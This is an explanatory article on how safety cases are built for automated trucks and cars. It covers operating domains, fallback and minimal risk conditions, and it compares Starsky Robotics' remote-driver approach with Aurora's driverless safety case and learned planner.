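# Safety cases for automated vehicles that rely on a restricted operating domain and human fallback

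## What a safety case, an operating domain and a fallback are

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose sensors and computers do some or all of the driving. Before it carries people or freight on public roads, its developer has to persuade a regulator, an insurer or its own managers that it is safe enough. Nobody can test every situation that may arise on the road, so some developers confine the vehicle to certain roads, speeds and weather, such as a surveyed stretch of highway on a dry day. They leave whatever is still too hard for the vehicle to a person, who sits either in the driver's seat or at a distant desk with a data link. Starsky Robotics, an American truck start-up that closed in 2020, took this approach. Other developers also restrict where the vehicle drives but aim not to need a human for safety. A third group trains a general-purpose driving system on large amounts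 of data and intends to use it almost anywhere.

Their dispute uses a small set of terms, mostly from engineering standards, and several have narrower meanings than they seem to.

### The safety case

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a manual from the University of York, adopts a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a truck on one highway in daylight therefore does not show that the same truck is safe at night or in a city.

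The parts are a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a single hazard, an invented example might run:

- **Claim:** On the surveyed route, in dry daylight, the truck will not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane.
- **Argument:** The truck detects a stationary vehicle from at least 200 metres away and needs at most 120 metres to stop from its top speed.
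- **Evidence:** Braking tests with a fully loaded trailer, and a log of detection distances from 500 approaches to a parked car.

A full case supports one top claim with many such claims. It can fail even if every test result in it is accurate. It may omit a hazard. The example covers vehicles but not a person walking along the lane beside a broken-down car. It may also rely on an untested assumption. The 200 metre figure is valid only with a clear view. If the truck is following a van that swerves around a parked car at the last moment, the truck may not see the car until it is 60 metres away, half the distance it needs. Five hundred approaches on an empty test track would not have revealed this problem.

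Hawkins and colleagues address the weakness by marking the points in the argument where the developer must give a second argument about how far to trust an input. They mark both the list of hazards and the description of the setting in which the vehicle will operate. This helps but cannot fully remove the weakness, since no finite set of tests can show that a list of hazards is complete, so a reviewer has to judge how thoroughly the developer searched for them.

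The method does not settle how safe is safe enough, because Hawkins and colleagues take an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), a British specification, requires the developer to reduce risks until any further measure would take time, money or effort grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, a familiar test in British safety practice. It also separates the safety of the vehicle's own functions from operational safety, which covers the route, the other road users and the person who supervises. A developer who relies on a human fallback must therefore also provide evidence about that person.

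Regulators now rely heavily on safety cases. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built them around a safety case. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Where no fixed test decides approval, a gap in the safety case's argument weakens the basis for that approval.

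### The driving task and the operating domain

Most engineers take the rest of the vocabulary from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles. J3016 divides the driving task into six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and recognising what is there; responding to it; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn or signals. Choosing a destination and deciding whether and when to travel fall outside the driving task. This boundary helps anyone with a restricted system, because a dispatcher can avoid the hard problem of driving in snow by keeping the trucks in the yard when snow is coming, which requires no driving software.

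The operating domain, which J3016 calls the "operational design domain" (ODD), is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system. These can include geography, weather, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples has a highly restricted domain. A truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only along one prescribed set of roads.

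A domain exit occurs when conditions stop matching the operating domain while the system is driving. Some exits, such as the end of the mapped highway, are easy to foresee, but others happen without warning. SAE International gives the example of a highway system that needs visible lane lines. When it reaches a short stretch where the lines have worn away, it continues by using its map and following the vehicle ahead until the lines return. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the driver to take over. Under the SAE definitions, a brief lapse like the first need not count as an exit, because the system itself determines when a change in conditions requires a fallback.

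So the software has to judge whether it is still inside its own domain, and that judgement can be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues therefore split the top claim of a safety case in two. The developer must show that the vehicle is safe inside its operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. For the second claim, the developer must show that the vehicle recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions and has a strategy for limiting risk beyond it. Narrowing the domain shortens the list of hazards inside it, but doesn't by itself show that the vehicle is sufficiently safe outside, and may give the vehicle more boundaries to cross.

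### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is the response to an exit from the operating domain or to a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably. Under J3016, a person performing the fallback may resume driving or stop the vehicle. A system performing it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

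A system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback. Fallback needs equipment that keeps working after the failure, such as a backup power supply or a spare computing module. It may also need the ability to drive outside the domain, which J3016 allows for a time while the system performs the fallback. For example, if rain begins to fall on a truck whose domain is dry weather, the truck must still drive through the rain to reach the shoulder. A developer who excludes rain from the domain doesn't need evidence about long drives in rain, but still needs evidence about those last few hundred metres.

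"Minimal risk" also suggests more safety than its definition requires. A stop in the current lane, a stop on the shoulder and an automatic return to the depot can all qualify, although a truck stopped in a live highway lane at night is at far greater risk than one in a depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary on the term's ambiguity. Fowler uses "stable, safe condition", which is stronger than SAE's wording and harder to guarantee. The UN drafters chose weaker wording in an amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, which replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Another text on GlobalAutoRegs lists a stop in lane, a stop on the shoulder, an exit from the highway and a drive to the nearest parking spot as possible end states, without prescribing any of them. The first part of the international standard for these manoeuvres,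 ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), covers the straight stop and the in-lane stop, neither of which takes the vehicle to the shoulder. When a developer reports that a vehicle "reached a minimal risk condition", it is therefore useful to ask where the vehicle stopped.

### Who has to act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The SAE levels rank systems by how they divide the work between person and machine. The differences are clearest when something breaks, for example when a car's forward radar fails on a highway.

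At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. The system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver must correct the car immediately when needed, whether or not a warning sounds.

At Level 3 the system does the entire driving task inside its domain, and the person does not have to supervise it. If, for example, the radar fails, the system issues a transition demand (the term in J3016 is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps while slowing down. The person then has to take over. SAE also expects the person to notice an evident breakdown in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, without any alert. If the person does not respond, a separate vehicle function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path.

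At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. The car may still prompt someone to take over when the highway ends, but safety does not depend on their doing so.

A Level 4 system, unlike a Level 3 system, is guaranteed to perform the fallback without a person. A system that can pull over by itself when there is a free shoulder, but needs a person when there is none, is still Level 3. J3016 allows that person to be outside the vehicle. It distinguishes remote driving, in which the person operates the vehicle in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person only advises a vehicle that drives itself.

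An automation level describes the roles that the manufacturer designed, not how well the system performs them. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) has plainer short descriptions, such as "human driving not needed to mitigate risk" for Level 4, and includes a note that it is not a safety standard. Calling a truck "Level 4" is therefore a claim, and the safety case has to supply the argument and evidence for it.

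### The driving software

Most driving software works in four steps, repeated many times a second. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and locates the vehicle on its map. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

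Developers differ most over planning, as a single lane change can show. A truck is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind a slower vehicle and could move left to pass. In the left lane, a car 50 metres behind the truck is doing 33 metres per second, so it gains 8 metres every second. If the lane change takes 5 seconds, the car will have gained 40 metres and will be 10 metres behind the truck, or 1.25 seconds from contact if nobody brakes.

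A rule-based planner generates several candidates: stay, move now, or move after the car has passed. Engineers have written a rule that rejects any manoeuvre leaving less than, say, 4 seconds to contact. They have also written a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things such as delay and harsh braking, and the planner picks the permitted candidate with the lowest total. Here it waits, and anyone can find the rule that made it wait and change the number. But if perception misjudges the car's speed as 26 metres per second, the predicted gap after 5 seconds is 45 metres and contact is 45 seconds away. The rule is still sound, but because its input is false, it lets the truck pull out in front of a fast car.

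A learned planner can start from the same list of objects and predictions, but a neural network trained on recorded human driving or by trial and error in simulation produces the path. The network may also wait, or it may pull out earlier than the rule would allow because, in its training data, a car that had begun to slow usually let the truck in. The 4-second margin is not written anywhere in the code, so engineers have to run the scene repeatedly with different gaps and speeds to learn what margin the network keeps. They can add a safety checker, a small program that recalculates the time to contact and vetoes the manoeuvre at 1.25 seconds. But if the checker takes its speeds from the same perception software, it will miss the misjudged car too.

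An end-to-end network takes in camera images and outputs a path or steering command. It may never output the speed of the car behind as a number, so a checker needs its own way to measure it. Engineers also have more trouble tracing a bad lane change to its cause, because a missed car and a bad decision look the same from outside. Some systems fall between the categories, because their developers train all the steps together but still have the network output the objects it has detected.

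### Three standards, and the question at issue

Three standards cover different parts of showing that such a system is safe. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic equipment. Under it, the developer works out what harm a failed sensor, chip or program could cause, rates that harm partly by how well a driver could control the situation, and designs the equipment so that a fault does not lead to it. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. Fowler takes its definition from the 2019 version, which also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons", such as a driver dozing off in a car that needs supervision. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists in detail the topics it must address, but does not set a driving test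 for the vehicle.

None of the three determines how much of driving to automate, so the developer has to decide which parts to handle in software, which to exclude from the domain, and which to leave to people. If the software handles rain, for example, the developer needs evidence that it drives well in rain. If the domain excludes rain, the developer needs evidence that the vehicle detects rain in time and stops somewhere tolerable. If a person takes the wheel when rain starts, the developer needs evidence that this person will be awake, informed and quick enough. Roadworks, merging traffic and debris in the lane present the same choice.

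## The case for a narrow domain, simple software and a remote driver

Starsky Robotics used software to drive its truck on the highway and a remote driver in an office to drive it everywhere else. When something failed, the truck had to reach a safe state, such as a stop on the shoulder. People who favour this design argue that it makes the safety case small enough to finish. A truck that follows a highway its developer has already surveyed has only a few tasks, and engineers can specify, quantify and test each one.

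### How Starsky's trucks worked

In *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020), his essay on the company's closure, founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher traces the company's origins to an obsession with driverless trucks that began in 2015. His design kept a remote driver involved throughout the trip. FreightWaves reported in *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* that this driver watched video from the truck's cameras and had a steering wheel and other controls. They drove the truck from the distribution centre to the highway, where the automation took over. They then monitored the truck, helped with decisions that depended on context, and took back control at the exit for the last miles.

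In December 2018 Starsky published a voluntary safety self-assessment, a document in which developers in the United States explain their approach to safety to the public and the government. The company's director of safety policy summarised it in HackerNoon's *Enhancing Highway Safety for the Long-Haul*. The director wrote that the trucks would drive themselves only on highway routes that Starsky had surveyed and authorised, and only in the light, weather and traffic it had specified for each route. Within those limits Starsky could define "narrow, deterministic tasks", such as staying in lane and adjusting speed to the traffic ahead. It could then set a performance standard for each task and test whether the truck met it.

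Seltz-Axmacher argued for keeping the software simple largely to limit engineering work. Competitors were impressing investors with trucks that could sometimes decide to change lanes or drive on surface streets. FreightWaves quotes his estimate that going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable takes 10 to 1,000 times more work. Starsky could leave many such decisions to its remote driver.

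He also believed that supervised machine learning, in which engineers train a network on labelled examples, was becoming exponentially more expensive to improve. Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020) reproduces his evidence, in which he compared teams of different sizes. Comma.ai, with 5 to 15 engineers, had a system that performed not very differently from that of Tesla's team of more than 100. Starsky, with 30, was one of three companies to have run unmanned tests on public roads. This comparison is weak evidence for a general law about machine learning, and it describes the software of 2020. It better supports the more modest claim that a small team can run an unmanned truck on a public highway if it leaves enough out of the system.

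Starsky took people out of its trucks in stages. By Seltz-Axmacher's account, in 2016 it had the first street-legal vehicle to do paid work with nobody behind the wheel. In 2018 one of its trucks made a fully unmanned run on a closed road. In 2019 a truck drove on the Florida Turnpike in ordinary traffic with nobody aboard, which he called a first for a live highway. That run showed the system could work in those conditions, but no single run could show how rarely it would fail or confirm the one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident that he claimed for it.

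### From "drive safely" to a test

Engineers cannot test "drive safely" directly because it does not define a pass, so they test specific requirements such as "stay in lane". In an example with invented numbers, a 2.6-metre-wide truck centred in a 3.7-metre lane has 55 centimetres on each side. The engineers require that no part of the truck or trailer drift more than 30 centimetres from its centred position. They drive the route with full and empty trailers and measure the drift. In gusts of 50 km/h, the empty trailer swings 40 centimetres and fails.

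The engineers could now improve the steering or forbid trips with an empty trailer when gusts exceed 40 km/h, provided that the trailer passes the test at that wind speed. Starsky's policy allowed for the second remedy. According to HackerNoon, the company would not operate trucks on a road in bad weather if the truck could not identify the lane lines well enough in those conditions. A failed test therefore does not have to delay the whole programme, because the developer can restrict when the truck operates.

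When adjusting its speed to traffic, the truck must leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. If both are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 39 metres. The truck takes 1 second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 103 metres to stop and must start at least 64 metres behind the car to avoid a collision. A standard of 80 metres leaves a margin of 16 metres, and tests on a track with a loaded trailer and a dummy car can show whether the truck meets it.

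Then another car cuts in 30 metres ahead. The truck is now 34 metres too close, although it did not cause the problem. If it slows by 2 metres per second, it needs 17 seconds to restore the minimum gap, and during that time it cannot avoid a collision if the new car brakes fully. Track tests cannot show how often this happens, because that depends on other drivers, but the developer can count cut-ins and hard braking on the surveyed highway. The narrow domain does not remove the uncertainty about other drivers, but it limits the data collection to one road.

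### The claims and what each assumes

HackerNoon gives Starsky's threshold for deployment: an unmanned truck must be as safe as the trucks already on American roads, or safer. That can serve as the top claim of a safety case. Five claims support it, each with its own assumption:

- **The specification describes the domain fully.** This assumes that the developer has thought of every condition that affects safety.
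- **The truck stays inside the domain.** This assumes that the truck, or the people who dispatch it, can recognise a limit before the truck crosses it.
- **The truck performs each task to its standard inside the domain.** This assumes that the list of tasks is complete and that the tests resemble the road.
- **The truck detects its own failures.** This assumes that every dangerous failure produces a sign that the monitoring software can pick up.
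- **The remote driver or a stop on the shoulder covers the rest.** This assumes that at least one of them is available whenever the truck needs it.

The claims depend on one another. The claim about tasks holds only while the truck stays inside its domain, because results from a dry test track are no evidence about a truck that has driven into rain. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) likewise separates the claim that the models behind the system's decisions are valid within the domain from the claim that the system remains within it. The claim about the remote driver and the shoulder matters especially because it has no backup. A remote driver may notice a fault that the truck has missed, but if the driver is unavailable and the truck can't stop on the shoulder, nothing else will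 prevent a crash.

The threshold becomes easier to meet as the domain narrows. A truck that drives only on a dry highway in daylight should crash less often than the average American truck, even if it drives no better than a person, because the average includes driving at night, in snow and through towns. The fair comparison is with human drivers on the same highway in the same conditions.

Engineers also need to turn "as safe as" into a target they can design to. ESPLANADE, a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo Technology, proposed a "quantitative risk norm", which Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, explains is a budget. The developer sets the highest acceptable frequency for each class of harm, from light injury to death, then sorts every possible incident into types and gives each type a limit that keeps the totals within the budget. Suppose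 the budget allows two serious injuries per 100 million kilometres, and one in ten rear-end collisions seriously injures somebody. A limit of ten such collisions per 100 million kilometres would then use half the budget for serious injuries.

Nobody can prove that an ordinary hazard list is complete, but Gyllenhammar and colleagues point out that a list of incident types can be complete by construction, because the developer can add a category for all other losses. The difficulty is then in estimating the frequencies, and the restricted domain helps with this too. For example, an estimate of how often deer run onto the road has to be right only for one highway, not for the whole country.

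### A sample domain

An invented specification for a truck like Starsky's might look like this.

| Condition | Permitted | How the truck stays inside | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Right-hand lane of one surveyed highway, junctions 4 to 31, no roadworks | Boundary on the map; check of roadworks notices before departure | The map is current and all roadworks appear in the notices |
| Speed | At most 90 km/h | Limit in the software | 90 km/h is safe on every curve of the route |
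| Light | One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | Clock | Daylight hours give the cameras enough light |
| Weather | No rain, snow or fog; visibility above 300 metres; gusts below 40 km/h | Forecast before departure; sensors on the truck | Conditions worsen slowly enough for the truck to stop first |
| Traffic | Flowing at 50 km/h or more; no police directing vehicles | Traffic reports before departure; sensors on the truck | The truck sees the end of a queue in time to brake |
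| Data link | Coverage from two mobile networks along the whole route | Survey of the route; constant measurement | The two networks do not fail together |

Developers can take the headings from ISO 34503, which sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions and for the format of a domain definition. Sweden has adopted the standard as SIS's *SS-ISO 34503:2023* (2023). The data link belongs in the table because the remote driver depends on it, and the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* identifies infrastructure and communication as important constraints for many autonomous road vehicles.

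The York guidance gives two main tests for a domain description: whether it covers all the important aspects of the environment, and whether it describes them in enough detail. The sample fails both. Its coverage is incomplete because it has no row for glare, yet it permits driving until an hour before sunset, when the sun may already be low enough to blind a forward camera on a westbound stretch. "No rain" lacks detail because it leaves unclear whether the truck may drive on a road still wet from a shower. A dispatcher could send the truck out on that road without breaking a rule, even though it would need more distance to stop and other vehicles would throw up spray.

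Those gaps matter to the people who run the trucks as well as to the engineers. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry standards body, argues that users need to know a system's true capabilities and limitations so that they do not misuse it. At a freight company, the user is often a dispatcher deciding whether to send out a late load when the forecast is uncertain.

The domain must also be broad enough for the vehicle to do its job. Warg recommends starting from the use case, meaning the trip the vehicle is supposed to make, and including in the domain every operating condition the trip requires. If the only road to the customer passes through a two-kilometre tunnel, a specification that excludes tunnels may be easy to defend, but the truck cannot make the delivery.

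### Four ways to stay inside the domain

A developer who leaves snow out of the safety case must make sure that the truck never drives in snow. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a condition for completing the safety case and offers four general strategies for meeting it. The paper came out of the ESPLANADE project, and Warg summarises the strategies in the project's final report.

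The developer can build some limits into the system. Warg's example is a maximum speed of 60 km/h. The software never commands a higher speed, so it needs no trigger to detect that the limit is near. The system can check other conditions before it accepts the trip, as a dispatcher might check for roadworks. The developer can also define a boundary in advance, such as a point on the map or a time of day by which the truck must have handed over or stopped. The truck has to measure the remaining conditions with its sensors as it drives.

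The ways of enforcing the domain's limits differ in how much the developer has to prove. For a built-in speed limit, tests of the software and the speed measurement may be enough. A check before departure gives good evidence about conditions at the start of the trip, but the developer must also give a reason to believe they will last, since a forecast from 9 a.m. is weaker evidence at noon. A boundary on the map depends on an accurate map and on the truck knowing its own position. Measurement on the road requires the most proof, because the sensor has to recognise the change and the truck has to react before the change becomes dangerous.

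One remedy is to add a buffer to the visibility limit. If tests show that the truck drives safely with 200 metres of visibility, the developer can set the limit at 300 metres so that the truck has time to stop before visibility falls below 200. This works for fog that thickens over several kilometres, but not for a bank of smoke that drifts across the road, where visibility can drop abruptly from 1,000 metres to 50.

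The four strategies also show that a narrow domain makes the safety case less dependent on perception, in addition to any reduction in the number of hazards. A system meant to drive anywhere has to recognise from its sensors what kind of road it is on, how much light there is and what the local layout requires. A truck that drives one highway by day can get much of this from a map and a clock, which are far easier to test than a perception system. It must still measure the weather and the behaviour of other road users as it drives, and these are some of the hardest measurements.

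In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) discuss the minimal risk condition as a means of keeping the system within its operating domain. For example, a truck whose domain excludes snow can stop before the snow arrives. They also argue for a hierarchy of such conditions, because a system can degrade in different ways. A truck that has lost one of two mobile networks might continue to the next rest area, one with a failed forward radar might head for the shoulder immediately, and one with failing steering might have to brake in its lane.

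### Failures, handovers and the shoulder

When Starsky's truck detected a problem that would compromise safe driving, its system had to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. Where possible, the remote driver helped bring the truck off the road, according to HackerNoon.

All of this depends on detecting faults. It is easy to notice when a camera stops sending pictures, but a camera with dirt on its lens may keep sending pictures in which a distant car no longer stands out, and the truck may treat the road as empty. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore require the perception system to report its own uncertainty and current capabilities in a statistically reliable way. If it reports 90 per cent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. They consider designing such a system an open research question, especially when it relies on machine learning. Limiting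 the truck to a few driving tasks does not solve this problem, since even staying in lane requires the system to detect when the lane lines are too faint to trust.

The remote driver adds another source of error, the handover. A Starsky trip included at least two, one getting onto the highway and one getting off. ESPLANADE studied handovers between a system and a driver in the vehicle, and the three hazards it identified apply to a remote driver too. In mode confusion, the driver's belief about who is driving doesn't match the system's mode. An unfair transition forces control on a driver or system that is not ready. A handover can also get stuck and last long enough to impair the driving.

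Suppose the truck approaches its exit and sends the remote driver a message handing over control, but the data link loses the message. The truck stops steering while the driver believes it is still steering, so nobody is driving. Under a better protocol, the truck stays in control until the driver has taken the wheel and the truck has received confirmation. Warg describes a procedure for finding such flaws. Engineers write out the sequence of messages and actions, work out what follows if each step fails, and trace every failure back to possible human errors and faulty components. If the remaining risk is too high, they redesign the handover. The results can go into the safety case as evidence.

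The lost message also shows why the remote driver and the stop on the shoulder cannot simply count as two independent layers of protection. A broken data link removes the driver just when it creates the need for a fallback. The developer therefore has to prove that the truck can reach the shoulder on its own when the link fails.

The narrow domain helps the developer show that the truck can stop safely. In ESPLANADE's example, a highway truck with a driver in the cab brakes to a standstill in its current lane if the driver does not take over. Starsky prefers to stop on the shoulder, which gets the truck out of traffic but requires more steering and a suitable place to stop. In the sample domain, the truck always uses the right-hand lane, so it never has to cross another lane to reach the shoulder. Surveyors can also record where the shoulder is too narrow. If they find a 600-metre bridge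 with no shoulder, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second needs 24 seconds to cross it. The developer must then prove that the truck can keep driving for 24 seconds after any single failure, or choose another route. A survey cannot show whether a broken-down car will be on the shoulder on a given day, so the truck still has to check for obstacles.

### What restriction removes and what it leaves

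A Level 3 highway chauffeur drives a private car on the highway while its driver reads, and a Level 4 robotaxi drives in part of a city with nobody at the wheel. Developers have restricted these systems in different ways, but both need a defined domain, a way to stay inside it, tests of each driving task, detection of failures and a fallback.

The highway chauffeur and the robotaxi differ most in their driving tasks. The chauffeur follows a lane, keeps its distance and copes with merging cars. The robotaxi also has to turn across oncoming traffic, pass a double-parked van and judge whether a person at the kerb is about to step out. It is hard to set a fixed numerical rule for these tasks, because the right response depends on what other people intend and what they expect the car to do. For example, a robotaxi that waits for a 10-second gap before every turn will be cautious at a quiet junction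 but may never move at a busy one. A developer who stays on the highway can leave most of these interactions out of the safety case.

The perception task shrinks less. People do sometimes stand on highways, for instance after a breakdown, so the developer of the chauffeur cannot drop pedestrians from the objects that the car must detect. The car also has to detect them from further away, because it needs more distance to stop. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 30 metres from 50 km/h and in about 145 metres from 130 km/h. Pedestrians are rarer on highways, but this also makes it harder to collect examples for testing.

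The change in fallback has a separate cause, the level of automation. The robotaxi's developer needs evidence about backup equipment and places to stop, while the chauffeur's developer needs evidence about a driver it has never met, who may be absorbed in reading when the transition demand comes. The chauffeur's developer would still need that evidence if the system moved from the city to the highway or got better at lane-keeping.

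Starsky automated driving only on certain roads, as the chauffeur does, but with nobody in the cab, as in a robotaxi. It could keep the list of automated tasks short, and it could choose and train its remote drivers, which a car maker cannot do with its customers. But the safety case needed evidence that the truck could stop by itself when the data link failed and that the remote drivers could handle whatever the software left to them, in addition to the tests of "stay in lane".

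## The case for driverless operation inside a narrow domain

The American company Aurora Innovation hauls freight on highway routes in the southern United States. It restricts where its trucks drive, as Starsky did, but has no remote drivers. Each truck does all of its own driving, including the fallback. Staff at a control centre can advise a truck, but the truck's safety must not depend on their answering in time.

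A truck that relies on a human fallback must still drive itself for the first seconds after a failure. At 65 miles per hour it covers 29 metres every second, so if a person needs 10 seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, the software has to drive 290 metres safely with the fault already present. The software also needs to handle the case where the person never responds. A developer who can prove that the software can do both has already proved most of what the truck needs to stop without help, and adding the person introduces a handover that can itself go wrong.

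This reasoning applies only to failures that leave seconds to respond. When a road is unexpectedly closed, a person with five minutes may find a way past it. Aurora keeps staff for that purpose, and the truck only has to stay safe while it waits for them.

The robotaxi company Waymo (2016) similarly observed that nobody can install a backup human in an ordinary car to take over the moment the driver gets tired or distracted. Its own cars carried a second computer whose only job was to monitor the main one and act as its backup. According to Financial Express, Texas law now requires an autonomous vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if a system failure prevents it from driving.

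### Aurora's safety case

Aurora has published the top levels of its "safety case framework". *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), written by two Aurora staff, describes the framework as the full set of claims from which the company picks those that apply to a particular vehicle and use. Aurora's top-level claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and five claims, labelled G1 to G5, support it.

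G1, "Proficient", is the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that engineers sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the truck can handle them. Icy roads are a known danger, so Aurora does not send trucks out on them. The difficult dangers are those nobody has thought of. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry windmill blades, so the system fails to track such a load properly.

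As part of the evidence for G1, Aurora's engineers simulated the fatal collisions that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. They concluded that their system would have prevented all 29 collisions in which it could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. This evidence is useful but one-sided, because crashes that humans started cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

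G2, "Fail-Safe", is the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe when something breaks. The safety case relies on this claim for most of the assurance that Starsky drew from its remote driver.

G3, "Continuously Improving", is the claim that Aurora evaluates and corrects every identified safety problem that poses an unreasonable risk. Aurora looks for these problems by tracking measures such as hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed and prompts an investigation. G4, "Resilient", covers foreseeable misuse and events the truck cannot avoid, such as a cyberattack or a collision caused by another driver. After a collision, the truck immobilises itself so that rescuers can approach it. G5, "Trustworthy", concerns the company rather than the vehicle, for example whether employees can report a danger without being punished.

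Aurora (2022) counted about 200 safety case claims for trucks with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Beuse and Lieu explain that without an operator, the safety case no longer needs claims about hiring, training and monitoring one, but it needs others, such as the truck's ability to reach a minimal risk condition after a fault. The number of claims is a crude measure of difficulty, but the increase suggests how much the safety case had relied on the operator.

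Aurora calls a safety case "closed" when it is complete. If the truck passes the tests for a requirement, the team updates the evidence and closes the claim. If the truck fails, a board of senior executives can have the risk resolved or reduced, or accept it. A closed safety case may therefore include risks that the company has knowingly accepted. Aurora acknowledges that some risk always remains. Outside auditors have reviewed the company's safety management, but its own executives decide whether to launch. Beuse and Lieu oppose making safety cases compulsory because they fear that companies would then write them to satisfy an inspector.

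### A narrow domain with many tasks

Aurora's first driverless route ran between a terminal south of Dallas and one north of Houston. The safety report set limits of 25 miles per hour for sustained wind and 35 for gusts, and postponed driving in bad weather until later in 2025. MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026* reported that by early 2026 the company was operating on 10 routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona and driving at night, in rain and in fog.

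The software does not allow autonomous driving outside the approved domain, and it restricts routes by road type, speed and traffic signals. Other limits depend on the truck's own measurements. If spray or dust impairs the sensors, the truck cleans them, slows down if cleaning is not enough, and pulls over in severe cases.

This domain is geographically narrow but still requires many driving tasks. Aurora names 11 abilities, including merging, changing lanes, crossing intersections, passing through roadworks and responding to pedestrians and emergency vehicles. Starsky could omit many of these because its remote driver drove the truck through the streets at each end of the trip. Aurora had no such driver, so it had to automate street driving too. It shortened these drives by placing its terminals outside dense urban areas, but even a short drive to the highway may include a traffic light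 and a pedestrian crossing the road.

### Learned driving inside fixed rules

In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), argues that no simple set of rules can handle even a lane change in traffic. If the gap is small and the car behind slows slightly, its driver may be making room or may be slowing for another reason. The right choice also depends on how soon the truck has to exit. Urmson also rejects using a single network trained to imitate people, because it would learn bad habits such as rolling through stop signs, and its developers would have to patch them one by one.

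Aurora's planner combines the two approaches. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that the software proposes many possible manoeuvres, ranks them, starts on the best one, and repeats this many times a second. It leaves out any path the truck could not physically follow. A learned model then gives each remaining proposal a reward, a number for how good it is.

Engineers train this model on recordings of expert drivers. In the maximum entropy model that Bagnell uses, the probability that an expert would choose proposal *i* depends on its reward *R*:

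P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

Suppose a truck comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the model assigns a reward of 2 to waiting, 1 to changing lanes now and 0 to braking hard. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the model predicts a 67 per cent chance that an expert would wait, a 24 per cent chance of a lane change and a 9 per cent chance of hard braking. If the recorded expert changed lanes, training raises the reward for doing so in similar scenes. For scenes too rare to record, staff can label which of two manoeuvres is better.

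Engineers then add "invariants", constraints that must hold throughout the drive. The truck must stop at red lights and stay on the roadway, and it must not avoid one collision by causing another. Many invariants cover rare events, such as a car coming the wrong way down the interstate, where there is little data and even expert drivers may make mistakes.

Bagnell points out that engineers can write an invariant such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the software meaningfully represents where the roadway is. Aurora therefore builds the system so that engineers can check its intermediate predictions, such as the colour of a traffic light or the likely movement of the car ahead. If a truck fails to move off at a green light, Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, would have engineers check whether the software missed the light, misread its colour, predicted that another car would run its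 own red light, or simply made a bad decision.

He also argues that separate checks require far less data. Suppose a vehicle must handle 20 lighting conditions and 50 traffic patterns. Testing every combination takes 1,000 tests, but engineers need only 70 if they can check separately how the vehicle reads a traffic light and how it responds to traffic. This works only where the two do not affect each other. A tall trailer in the next lane can hide the traffic light, so at least some combinations still need testing.

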